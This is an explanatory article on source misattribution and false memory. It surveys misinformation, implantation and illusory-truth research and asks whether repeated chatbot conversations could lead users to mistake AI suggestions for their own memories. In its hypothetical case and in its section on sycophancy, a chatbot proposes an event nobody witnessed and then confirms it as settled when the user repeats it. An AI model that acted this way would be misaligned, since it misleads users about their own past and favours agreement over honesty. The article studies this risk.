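# Can repeated conversations with an AI make users misattribute the source of their memories?

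## What does it mean to misattribute the source of a memory?

Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person remembers information but is wrong about where it came from. Most instances are minor. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry by Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell, gives the examples of telling a joke to the friend who first told it to you and being unable to say whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. It also gives a serious example, in which a person mistakes a dream of childhood abuse for a memory of a real event. Psychologists have studied such errors for decades. Chatbots are a newer source of information, and people can also lose track of which information came from them.

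Suppose a user named Ruth tells a chatbot about a family quarrel at a lake when she was seven. She remembers shouting, wet towels and a silent drive home. The chatbot asks where her father was, and when she isn't sure, it suggests that he may have walked off and left her there, which would explain why she still hates to be kept waiting. She returns to the subject in several more conversations. Months later, she tells her sister that she remembers their father walking away along the shore. In fact, he was on the jetty the whole time, tying up the boat.

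Ruth accurately remembers what was suggested but has forgotten that it reached her on a screen, thirty-odd years after the quarrel. She would be making the same error even if the suggestion were true. If her father really had walked off without her seeing it, she would be right about what happened at the lake but wrong to think she remembered watching him go.

### An experience, a fact or an idea of one's own

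Ruth mistakes a suggestion for something she experienced. This is the error that worries courts, and the best-known related laboratory finding is the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that people encounter after an event impairs their memory of it.

She could also have mistaken the suggestion for an established fact. She would then be convinced that her father left but have no picture of it, and she might think her mother had told her. Similarly, someone might get a crime figure from a chatbot and later believe it came from a newspaper. Or she could mistake the chatbot's interpretation for her own idea and tell a friend that she worked out last winter why she hates waiting. Psychologists call this last mistake unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia.

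*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), which set out the most influential theory of these errors, treats eyewitness testimony, the absorption of fiction into fact, and cryptomnesia together because the same kind of judgement goes wrong in each. A person prone to one error isn't necessarily prone to the others, and the errors have different consequences. If Ruth mistakes an imagined experience for a real one, that changes what she would swear to. If she mistakes a suggestion for a fact, she gives it the authority of a better source than it had. If she wrongly thinks an idea is her own, she has little reason to check it. People may also make the opposite mistake and credit an AI with an idea that was theirs, as *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) points out.

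### How people judge where a memory came from

According to the source monitoring framework, proposed by Johnson and colleagues, memories are not stored with a label of their source. People work out where a memory came from when they remember it, usually without noticing that they are doing so.

People later recall only some features of an event, such as how things looked and sounded, where and when it took place, and what they felt and thought. The features that come back to mind tend to differ with the memory's source. Memories of things people saw or heard usually hold more sensory detail and more about place and time, while memories of things they imagined or reasoned out hold more traces of the mental effort that produced them. A person judges where a memory came from by comparing these features with what she expects of each kind of source and choosing the best match. *Monitoring what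 is real*, a study of how people tell real from imagined events, gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so may conclude that it was on the radio and not on television.

People usually judge the source of a memory quickly. Johnson and Mitchell contrast these quick judgements with slower ones, in which the person looks for further information and reasons about it. In their example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week. People make the slower kind of judgement mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences. How much evidence they need before accepting a quick judgement varies with their motives, their beliefs about memory and the time they have.

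When the features that come to mind are too sparse to indicate a memory's source, people rely on cruder cues. Zindulka and colleagues name two, familiarity (the sense of having met something before) and fluency (how easily it comes to mind or reads). Both are reasonable guides, since things that really happened to us often feel familiar and come to mind easily, but anything we have recently heard several times does too. Fluency can also lead people to mistake others' ideas for their own, because they tend to take how easily they process an idea as a sign that they produced it themselves.

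The framework's most important feature for Ruth is that it explains correct and incorrect attributions by the same process, so a source misattribution doesn't require a malfunction. On average, people rate false memories as poorer in sensory detail than true ones, but the two ranges overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking experiences. In a classic demonstration that involves no outside suggestion, people who hear a list such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", which wasn't on the list. They probably thought of the word while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard.

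Ruth might gradually come to mistake the chatbot's account of the lake for her own memory. On the evening of the conversation, she is in no danger of this because she remembers the screen, the sofa and the chatbot's wording, none of which resembles a shore in summer. Over the following months she forgets those details, having had no reason to hold on to them. She still remembers the idea that her father left and the picture she formed while reading about it. That picture includes the real shore, her father's real coat and the anger she really felt. She expects a memory from the age of seven to be patchy, so the gaps don't make her doubt it. And because she has discussed the scene several times, it comes to mind easily.

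*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016), a review of attempts to suggest childhood events to adults, reports Johnson's list of conditions that should make false memories more likely: more imagery, less access to information that would contradict the event, and features borrowed from real events. Ruth's case meets all three. The list suggests that her risk is higher, but it doesn't estimate how many people in her position would make the same memory error. The number could be very small.

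### Having met something, and knowing where

The framework helps explain the difference between item memory, which is remembering that one has met something before, and source memory, which is remembering where, when or from whom. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of a diner who remembers enjoying a dish and needs to know which restaurant served it. Source memory is harder. It suffers more than item memory when people pay poor attention when they first encounter something, and it gets worse when the possible sources are similar. Ruth correctly recognizes the idea of her father leaving as one she has met before, but her source memory has failed.

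False memory also differs from false belief. Someone with a false memory has the experience of recollecting an event that didn't happen, while someone with a false belief only thinks it happened. We all believe things about our own lives that we can't recollect, and *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) gives the example of one's own first birthday party. Theorists once assumed that anyone who remembered an event also believed it had happened. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* describes that model and the people who don't fit it because they still have a memory they know to be false. The psychologist Jean Piaget kept a vivid image of a kidnapping attempt in his infancy long after he learned that his nanny had made it up. In a survey reported in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, 106 of 377 people described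 a memory they had stopped believing. One recalled being chased by geese at an eighth birthday party and suspected that the scene came from a television show.

*Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the distinction between remembering an event and believing it happened can change the measured rate of false memory. The 123 participants received short accounts of four events from their childhood. Three were true, and the researchers had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shop at the age of five. After a written survey and two interviews with steady encouragement to remember more, 17 people (13.8%) said that they remembered getting lost. Another 64 (52%) had no memory of it but believed that it had happened, which brings the total to 66%. Independent coders, who applied a version of an older scoring scheme to the interview transcripts,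 found a false memory in 35% of participants.

Belief and memory also changed differently after the interviewers revealed the deception. Belief dropped at once, from 52% to about 7%. Reported memory fell only from 13.8% to 11% that day, and was 6% three days later. Of the 13 people who still reported a memory straight after the explanation, nine no longer believed it. One participant who found it hard to let go of the event said this was because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". The numbers in these last comparisons are small, but they fit other findings that social information changes belief more readily than recollection.

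### Why a yes or no is not enough

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth whether her father left her at the lake, and she says yes. At least five states of mind could explain her answer.

| Behind Ruth's answer | "Did your father leave?" | "How do you know?" |
|---|---|---|
| She pictures him walking away and takes the picture for a memory | Yes | "I saw it." |
| She has no picture, but thinks her mother told her | Yes | "My mother told me." |
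| She thinks she worked it out for herself | Yes | "I worked it out." |
| She remembers the chatbot's suggestion and finds it convincing | Yes | "A chatbot suggested it, and I think it's right." |
| She has no idea, but leaving would have been like him | Yes | "I'm guessing." |

Only the top three rows are source misattributions. In the fourth, Ruth has a false belief but knows where she got it, which is an error of judgement rather than memory. An experiment that counts "yes" answers would group all five together. Asking people whether they "remember" something doesn't solve the problem, because they use the word loosely. Brewin and Andrews describe a Dutch study in which two-thirds of participants seemed to say that they had memories of film of the politician Pim Fortuyn's assassination, though no such film exists. When the researchers questioned them more closely, 80% of those statements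 turned out to be about beliefs rather than recollections.

In a source test, participants report where each item came from, not only whether it is true or familiar. They usually first say whether they have encountered an item before, with new items mixed in, and then choose its origin from a set of options. A week after a writing session, Zindulka and colleagues showed people short texts mixed with unfamiliar ones and asked whether they had worked on each, and whether the idea and the wording were their own or made with a chatbot. The researchers knew the true origin of every text, so they could score each answer as right or wrong.

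Source tests have weaknesses of their own. People who have forgotten where a memory came from sometimes choose the most likely source instead of admitting they don't know. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who decides that a statement came from a left-wing newspaper because it sounds left-wing. Ruth might likewise choose "I saw it" because people usually witness the events of their own childhood. Researchers have mathematical models that separate memory from this sort of guessing, but the models need many items per person, far more than one quarrel at a lake. Being asked "how do you know?" also prompts people to check their memories more slowly than they usually do, so a source test may well find fewer errors than Ruth would make while chatting to her sister. A source test is still much the better instrument, and a study without one can't show which row of the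 table its participants were in.

### What a chatbot does in a conversation

Ruth's chatbot did several things that could affect these judgements. It asked about a gap in her memory, which led her to look for something to fill it, and it suggested an event that would. In later conversations it might add the time of day or the look on her father's face, which are the kinds of details people expect from real events. It also linked the supposed abandonment to her dislike of waiting, which made the event seem more plausible without providing any evidence for it.

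It may also have agreed with her too readily. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The usual definition goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that five AI assistants of the time favored responses that matched users' beliefs over truthful ones. Later models show the same tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The base models, which have only learned to predict text, largely lacked the tendency to drop an answer when the user objected, but every version trained further to be an assistant had it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly,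 to include flattery and excessive validation, and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

"At the expense of accuracy" is hard to apply when nobody in the conversation knows the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a definition that fits Ruth's case better. A response is sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the response moves towards it, and independent judgement suffers as a result, whether or not the answer is false. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement don't count. If Ruth writes "I think he left me there", a reply that this must have been frightening to think about is only kind. A reply that yes, he abandoned her, is sycophantic, because the chatbot has no information about the lake except what Ruth has typed. Sycophancy can't explain where the suggestion came from, since the chatbot made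 it before Ruth did. It comes in afterwards, when Ruth has half adopted the idea and repeats it, and the chatbot confirms it as settled.

Finally, chatbot replies are less distinctive than a friend's guesses about what happened. A friend has a face, a voice, a kitchen, and perhaps a known habit of dramatising. Chatbot replies appear as text in the same window and in much the same tone, whatever the subject, and their phrasing is often fitted to what the user has just written. Zindulka and colleagues argue that this gives people few cues for telling the AI's words from their own. The argument applies less well to Ruth's memory of the lake at first, because a chat window and a shoreline are very different sources. It applies better as she forgets the window but still remembers the shoreline, which she did see.

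## How can another person's suggestion become a memory?

Psychologists have found that a few words from another person can change what a witness reports. In the standard experiment, participants see an event, usually in slides or a film. Some then receive false information about one detail, often buried in a question or a written account, while others receive accurate or neutral information. Finally, everyone takes a memory test. A misinformation effect occurs when the misled participants do worse on that detail than the others.

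The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus made this design famous in the 1970s. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed slides of a car hitting a pedestrian to 1,242 people over five experiments and a pilot study. In the first experiment, some participants saw the car, a red Datsun, at a stop sign, and the others saw it at a yield sign. Everyone then answered 20 questions about the accident, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. For half of the participants, this question mentioned the wrong sign. Because the question was about the other car, participants had little reason to check whether the sign was right.

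About 20 minutes later, the participants looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen from each pair. Of those whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one. Random guessing would be right half the time, so something made the misled participants favor the wrong sign.

Wiechert and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2025, according to the entry *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory* in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Other versions test many details and compare how often people accept suggested errors with how often they accept errors that nobody suggested. In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* (2023), misled participants accepted 41% of the false details they had read about and 9% of false details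 that were new to them.

Suggestions are more likely to take hold when people don't notice that they conflict with the original event. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024) explain in their review, *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, that suggestions also do more harm when something strains people's attention while they watch the event. Nobody seems to be immune, since the misinformation effect appears even in the rare people who can recall almost every day of their lives.

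### Altered, confused or only compliant

A wrong answer on the test can have several causes. Suppose a participant sees slides of a maintenance man with a hammer, reads an account that mentions a screwdriver, and then says the tool was a screwdriver. The suggestion may have altered her memory so that it no longer includes the hammer. Or she may have made a source misattribution, still remembering the hammer but thinking she saw the screwdriver when she only read about it. She may also know that she only read about the screwdriver, but choose it because she trusts the account or wants to give the answer the experimenters seem to expect. Or she may never have noticed the tool, in which case the suggestion filled a gap in her memory without damaging it.

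Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out in 1985 that the usual test can't separate these possibilities. For example, suppose 100 people saw a hammer and 40 remember it. If nobody misleads them, the other 60 guess between "hammer" and "screwdriver" and half are right, for a total of 70 correct answers. Now suppose another 100 people saw the hammer but then read about a screwdriver. Again, 40 remember the hammer. Of the other 60, 30 remember reading about the screwdriver and pick it, while 30 guess and 15 are right, for a total of 55. The misled group scores 15 points lower, even though reading about the screwdriver made no one forget the hammer.

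McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. Participants had to choose between the hammer and a tool that nobody had mentioned, such as a wrench. In the invented example, both groups would now score 70 if the suggestion left memory intact, because people who couldn't remember the hammer would guess. If the suggestion had wiped out the memory of the hammer in 20 of the 40 people who had it, the misled group would score only 60. In the real experiments, misled participants did about as well as the others, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no need to assume any damage to the original memory. In a later experiment with the same kind of test, misled people were as accurate as the others but slower to answer, whichever option they chose, so the suggestion had still interfered with something.

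The modified test is good at detecting a lost memory but can't detect a source misattribution, because it never offers the screwdriver as an answer. In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson used a source test. Their participants looked at a picture of an office and then read a description that mentioned objects not in the picture. One group only had to say whether each object had been in the picture, and misled participants often said yes to the suggested objects. Another group had to say whether they had seen each object, read about it, or both, and in that group the misinformation effect disappeared. Misled participants had the information to tell the two sources apart, but used it only when they had to name the source.

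Zaragoza and Sean Lane found in 1994 that source errors can be genuine and can persist even when a test asks directly about the source, which Lindsay and Johnson's result might seem to rule out. In five experiments, some misled participants still claimed to have seen things that had only been suggested to them. The frequency of these errors varied a good deal with the circumstances. People made more of them when the suggestion came inside a question about the event than when it came in a narrative, perhaps because they had to recall the scene to answer and put the suggested object into it. This is relevant to Ruth, whose chatbot asked her where her father was before it made its suggestion.

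Each of these explanations accounts for some wrong answers, and the mix changes with the test. The errors that matter for source misattribution are those people still make on a source test. These errors are real, but there are fewer of them than the results of a yes-or-no test imply.

### From a false detail to a false event

The people in the road sign experiments misremembered a detail of an accident they had seen. Whether a suggestion can add an event that never took place is a separate question, and Brassil and colleagues note that susceptibility to one kind of false memory is a poor guide to susceptibility to another. Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, tested this with soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. Two months after the soldiers returned, an interviewer subtly introduced information about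 a fictional event on the deployment. The soldiers said then that they hadn't experienced it, but seven months later 26% reported in a questionnaire that they had. This is a striking result for a single subtle suggestion, but this kind of questionnaire can't show whether the soldiers pictured the event or only thought it had happened.

Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell had already gone further in 1995, with the experiment known as "lost in the mall". *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the setup. For each of the 24 participants, Loftus and Pickrell used three true childhood stories, an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall, a written survey and two interviews, a procedure Greene and colleagues later followed. In the invented story, the child cried and an elderly woman came to help. A parent or older sibling had supplied the true stories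 and details such as where the family shopped, and had confirmed that no such event had happened. The researchers judged that six of the 24 participants remembered the invented event fully or partly. Loftus and Pickrell regarded this as proof that such memories could exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

Ira Hyman and Erica Kleinknecht later described how someone gets from a suggestion to a memory of this kind. First, she has to accept that the event could have happened. Then she has to construct it, as a story or a picture in her mind. Finally, she has to make a source monitoring error, mistaking what she constructed for something she experienced. The process can stop at any step. Plausibility matters a great deal at the first one. When Kathy Pezdek and colleagues had siblings suggest a childhood enema instead of getting lost in a mall, no one remembered it.

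The famous finding rested on only six people, so *Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with the 123 people whose beliefs Greene and colleagues tracked. The researchers excluded another 63 people because their relatives thought they might really have been lost as children. The interviewers were friendly but persistent, using prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

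Trained coders judged that 15% of participants had a false memory after the written survey, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. One participant, who had said the week before that she didn't remember anything, now described running down the stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt, "which is weird I'd remember that". Nobody had mentioned a skirt. Participants also reported more of the true events each time, from 75% in the survey to 87% in the final interview, so some of the increase in false memories may come simply from being asked again.

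The false memories were weaker than the true ones. Participants described them in fewer words and rated them as less clear. On a scale from 1 to 10, those coded as having a false memory rated their willingness to testify to it in court at 3.5 on average, compared with 6.7 for the true events. When the interviewers announced that one story was fake, 85% of participants identified it, although they could do this partly by elimination, since the true stories were often family favorites.

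Outsiders saw memories in the interviews more often than the coders or the speakers themselves did. Murphy and colleagues gave short extracts from 111 of the interviews to 1,006 members of the public, who acted as jurors and didn't know that any of the events were false. The jurors thought the speaker was remembering the event in 39% of cases. In the same interviews, the coders found a memory in 32%, and only 12% of the speakers said they had one.

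### How researchers decide that someone has a false memory

Researchers in these studies can't observe memories directly, so they read and classify transcripts. Murphy and colleagues used three categories. They counted a memory as full if the participant substantially remembered the event, even with minor details missing, and as partial if the participant showed any element of remembering beyond speculation. They classified everything else as no memory. They found full memories in 8% of participants and partial memories in 27%, so partial memories make up most of the headline figure of 35%.

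*A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) applies one standard for false memory to all eight studies. Each team had defined false memory differently, so the published rates couldn't simply be averaged. Instead, Scoboria and colleagues obtained the original transcripts of 423 participants and had new raters code them all. The events suggested to participants included a hot-air balloon ride and a bowl of punch spilled at a wedding.

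The raters checked whether the person accepted the suggestion, added details to it, described mental images, told a coherent story, expressed emotion, said they remembered, and did not reject the memory. They scored most of these seven features on a four-point scale. The category of each transcript then depended mainly on its scores for acceptance, added detail (elaboration) and imagery. Here are the resulting categories, with lines that Ruth might say in each.

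| Category | What the transcript had to show | What Ruth might say | Share of 423 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No acceptance of the event | "I don't think that happened." | 36.2% |
| Accepted | Some acceptance, but too little of the rest | "He must have left. It would have been like him." | 23.0% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with any added detail and any imagery | "Yes, he left. I have a faint picture of him walking." | 8.5% |
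| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, detail and imagery | "I remember him going off along the stones, and the stones were wet." | 10.8% |
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate detail and imagery | "I remember it clearly. He had his grey coat on and he never looked back." | 11.1% |
| Rejected | Vivid description, but the person denies remembering | "I can see it all, but I don't think it's a memory." | 10.4% |

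The three kinds of false memory total 30.4%. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without meeting the criteria for remembering it. Saying "I remember" wasn't enough to put someone in a memory category, because people may say it to be cooperative. Even so, explicit claims to remember matched the categories well, occurring in 91% of the full and robust cases, 36% of the partial ones and 8% of the accepted ones.

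The rate also varied with the experimenters' methods. It was 46.1% when they used personal details such as the name of a real teacher, asked participants to imagine the event, and described it in words without a doctored photograph. It was 26.3% otherwise. These figures come from different studies, and the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to these methods, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

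The measured rate of false memories can depend heavily on how researchers code participants' accounts. In a well-known 2015 study, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of the students to whom they had suggested a crime in their early teens came to remember committing it. According to Drouin and colleagues, that rate fell to between 26% and 30% when another team, led by Kimberley Wade, recoded the transcripts under stricter schemes that separated memories from beliefs.

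### The dispute over the rates

The British psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews have argued for a decade that researchers exaggerate how easily people acquire false memories. In their 2016 review, they reserve "full memory" for cases where someone has a recollective experience and is confident that it corresponds to a real event. They estimated that 47% of participants across the implantation studies had some recollective experience of the false event, but that at most 15% had anything likely to count as a full memory.

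Scoboria and colleagues objected strongly to that phrase. They argued that an average across very different procedures can't set a limit on what happens elsewhere, since false memories are rare under some conditions and common under others. The objection is sound, but the two sides' numbers are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Andrews and Brewin (2016), in *False Memories and Free Speech*, pointed out that their 15% lies between the pooled analysis's figures of 11% for robust memories and about 22% for robust and full memories together. They also conceded that an upper bound is a matter of judgement. Much of the disagreement was about whether to count partial memories and what to call them.

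The dispute resumed when Murphy and colleagues made their transcripts public. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin checked the 43 cases that the coders had classed as false memories for six core details of the invented story: the participant's age, the mall, being lost for a long time, crying, the elderly woman and the reunion. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two of the six. Of those with partial memories, 58% didn't recall being lost at all, and neither did two of the ten with full memories.

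About half of the 43 also described real experiences that resembled the story. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin quote one participant who couldn't remember the suggested occasion but said that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence". When they removed people with possibly true memories, required a minimum of core details, and took into account whether participants themselves said they remembered, five people were left, or 4% of the sample.

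Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, replied that memory is reconstructive, so we should expect false memories to contain pieces of real ones. Excluding everyone who mentions a real experience would therefore also exclude people who have false memories. They added that even a low rate of false memories can have serious practical consequences. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, criticized the choice of details and the way they were counted. For example, none of the participants with full memories mentioned being five years old, and a tally gives the name of the mall the same weight as being lost in it.

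Both sides have a point about real experiences, and considering where each detail came from helps to show where each is right. Someone who remembers really getting lost in a different shop, and says it was a different shop, has made no error. If they add the elderly woman from the researchers' story to that memory, they have misattributed her, however much of the rest is true. Counting core details doesn't distinguish these two cases, so the 35% figure probably includes some accurate memories like the first, and the 4% figure probably leaves out some misattributions like the second.

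Using the participants' own answers avoids part of the problem. Of the 17 people who said at the end that they remembered being lost, eight had already reported a memory in the written survey, so only nine of the other 105 participants went from not remembering to saying they did over the interviews. Three of the 17 still claimed the memory after learning about the deception, and may really have been lost. A simple yes is ambiguous, but a coder's interpretation isn't better evidence of what participants remember than their own account.

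The coding is also less reliable than the percentages make it look. Kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, note that psychologists usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. Murphy and colleagues reached 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin's agreement on some details was as low as 0.49. Different coders could have changed either figure. In October 2025, Drouin and colleagues were still asking researchers to agree on definitions of full and partial memories and to report the two separately.

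### What the experimenters had that a chatbot lacks

Researchers also disagree about whether the laboratory rates are too high or too low for ordinary life. Scoboria and colleagues describe the pressure in these studies as brief and fairly mild, and expect stronger techniques to mislead more people. Szojka and colleagues think the rates are too high, because the experimenters supply a ready-made story, place it among true ones and ask for it three times, and participants have no reason to suspect a trick.

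Above all, participants think that the story comes from a relative who was there. Andrews and Brewin consider this deception the main cause of the laboratory results, and point out that a therapist can't replicate it because the therapist wasn't present. Ruth's chatbot wasn't present either, although she has typed in the kind of personal detail that was associated with higher rates in the pooled analysis. Her father's departure is also plausible, since families quarrel and people walk off. But she has no witness who vouches for it, and no implantation study of this kind shows how often a suggestion becomes a memory without one.

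## What do repetition and agreement add to a suggestion?

Ruth's chatbot can't vouch for its suggestion as a relative could, but unlike a single misleading question, it can bring the suggestion up again in later conversations and agree with her when she repeats it. Psychologists have studied both repetition and agreement using human interviewers, films and printed statements, so applying their results to Ruth's conversations is an inference.

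### Meeting the same suggestion again

In 1996, Maria Zaragoza and Karen Mitchell tested whether repeating a suggestion makes it more misleading. Participants watched a video of a burglary and then answered questions about it, some of which mentioned details that weren't in the video. The questions mentioned each false detail once, three times or not at all. When later tested on where the details came from, participants were more likely to claim with high confidence that they had seen a detail in the video if it had been suggested three times rather than once. Repetition also made them more likely to say that they consciously remembered seeing it.

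Each question that repeats a false detail may lead someone to picture the burglary with the detail in it, and a richer picture is easier to mistake for something she saw. The result could have gone the other way, because meeting the detail in three questions also gives her three chances to learn that it came from the questions.

In a companion study the same year, Mitchell and Zaragoza kept the number of exposures to a suggestion the same but varied their context, for example by changing the medium. People who met a suggestion in varied contexts were more likely to misremember it as part of the event than people who met it each time in the same context. If the same questionnaire mentions a screwdriver three times, the reader links the screwdriver to that questionnaire three times. If she reads about it once, hears about it once and sees someone talk about it once, she links it only weakly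 to each occasion. The screwdriver becomes just as familiar, but no single source stands out when she tries to recall where it came from.

Salan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in encoding context benefits item recognition*, found that people recognized repeated items better when the context had changed between repetitions. But varied contexts also harm source memory, so a person can become surer that she has come across an idea before while becoming worse at remembering where.

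Several sources don't always mislead people more than one does, though. In a 2012 study, Jeffrey Foster and colleagues had people read eyewitness reports that contained false claims about an event. Repeated claims misled readers more than claims made once, but it made no difference whether one witness repeated the claim or three witnesses each made it. Both results may be right, since changing the speaker is different from changing the whole setting.

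Ruth might discuss her father with the chatbot on her phone on a train, at her desk, and aloud in the kitchen, and the topic that leads to him changes too. But the chatbot's tone and the look of the window stay much the same, which should help her remember that the idea came from the chatbot. The experiments suggest that her risk of misattributing it would rise if the idea also reached her by other routes, such as a diary entry about it or a friend who repeated it back to her.

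### Being told that one is right

In the other studies, witnesses supply the details themselves. In a 2001 experiment by Zaragoza and colleagues, participants watched a film clip and then answered an interviewer's questions, some of which had no true answer. For example, the interviewer asked where a character was bleeding after a fall, although he hadn't bled. The interviewer insisted on an answer even when participants protested that they didn't know, so they had to make one up. The interviewer responded neutrally to some of these made-up answers, repeating the answer and saying "O.K.," and confirmed others with feedback such as "That's right, knee is the correct answer."

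A week later, participants misremembered more of the confirmed inventions than of the others as things they had seen in the clip, and they were more confident in those false memories. One to two months after the interview, they were more likely to mention the confirmed inventions unprompted when they described the clip. A few words of praise had these effects even though participants had made up the answers themselves, under protest.

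Rich et al. extended the finding from details to whole events. Participants had to invent events to explain part of what they had witnessed, and a week later they gave their own account of what they had witnessed. Those who had received confirmatory feedback included more of their invented events in that account. The same was true in a second experiment, in which the researchers first warned participants that the interview had been misleading.

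The evidence that feedback increases false memories is consistent, but it comes from only a few experiments. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, pooled the research on people who had to invent answers. They found four studies of confirmatory feedback, but only one reported enough information to calculate an effect size. They therefore reviewed the other three in words, and concluded that feedback seemed to increase false memories.

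Twelve studies covered forced invention in general, with or without feedback. A randomly chosen person from the group that had to invent answers has a 67% chance of reporting more invented details than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. However, the effect was clear only when researchers compared different items within the same participants. When they compared separate groups, it was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant. Some of the damage may therefore come from the question itself, because asking where a man was bleeding implies that he bled. Ruth's chatbot could do the same by asking, "How long were you alone after he left?"

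Nobody forces Ruth to answer, but this may not protect her. In the pooled studies, people who gave an invented answer when they were free to say "I don't know" were more likely to report it again later than people who were forced to answer. Voluntary answers may come with more imagery. It is also possible that people who volunteer an answer already half believe it, in which case the error existed before they answered.

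Suppose that in her third conversation Ruth writes, "I think he had his grey coat on," and the chatbot replies, "Yes, that fits with how you've described him." The laboratory results suggest that she would later be more confident about the coat than if the chatbot had just said "I see". The comparison is imperfect because the interviewer in the 2001 study could plausibly have known what was in the film, whereas Ruth has reason to know that the chatbot wasn't at the lake. If she keeps that in mind, its agreement should count for less with her. Researchers have since tested a chatbot that told witnesses they were right, and this report covers those results with the other experiments on AI.

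Time may matter more for false memories of an entire event than for those of a detail such as a coat. In studies that Riesthuis and colleagues reviewed, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza had people watch a camp counsellor fall over, told them falsely that a prank had caused it, and made them invent the prank. After a week, participants who had been warned about the interview showed no reliable sign of remembering the prank as real. After eight weeks they did remember it as real, including some who had rejected it at one week. A follow-up a few months after Ruth's conversations could therefore detect an error that a test the next day would miss.

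### How repetition makes a statement seem true

Repetition also affects belief, even when there is no event to remember. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer because we have seen or heard it before. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days." Later they rate the truth of these statements mixed with new ones, and on average they rate the repeated ones as truer.

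*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. This estimate is corrected for small studies with weak results, which seem to be missing from the literature. Repetition raised ratings of false statements about as much as true ones. Ratings also rose when the repeated statement had the same meaning but different wording, although only 16 of the 366 results came from such tests. Those tests are more relevant to Ruth because a chatbot rarely repeats itself word for word.

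The usual explanation is fluency. People process a repeated statement more easily and take this ease as a sign of truth, without noticing that it came from repetition. Likewise, if the idea that her father left feels familiar, Ruth could conclude that he must have, even though it is familiar only because she has read it three times. Fluency is also one of the cues that people use to judge where a memory came from.

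Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested how belief grows over many repetitions. In two online experiments, 51 and 57 participants saw some trivia statements more often than others in a session of about an hour. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and new ones from 1 to 6.

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
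|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

A single earlier encounter produced more than half of the total rise in ratings in both experiments. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic: ratings rise with log(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier encounters. They compared this curve with a straight line for each participant, and on average the curve fitted the ratings better in both experiments.

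Belief seems to level off faster than a logarithm would, although the samples are too small to determine the exact shape of the curve. If the growth were exactly logarithmic, every doubling of *n* + 1 would add the same amount. In the first experiment, the first doubling (from no earlier encounter to one) added 0.51 points, the second (from one to three) added 0.24, and the third (from three to seven) added nothing. Differences beyond nine repetitions were not statistically significant.

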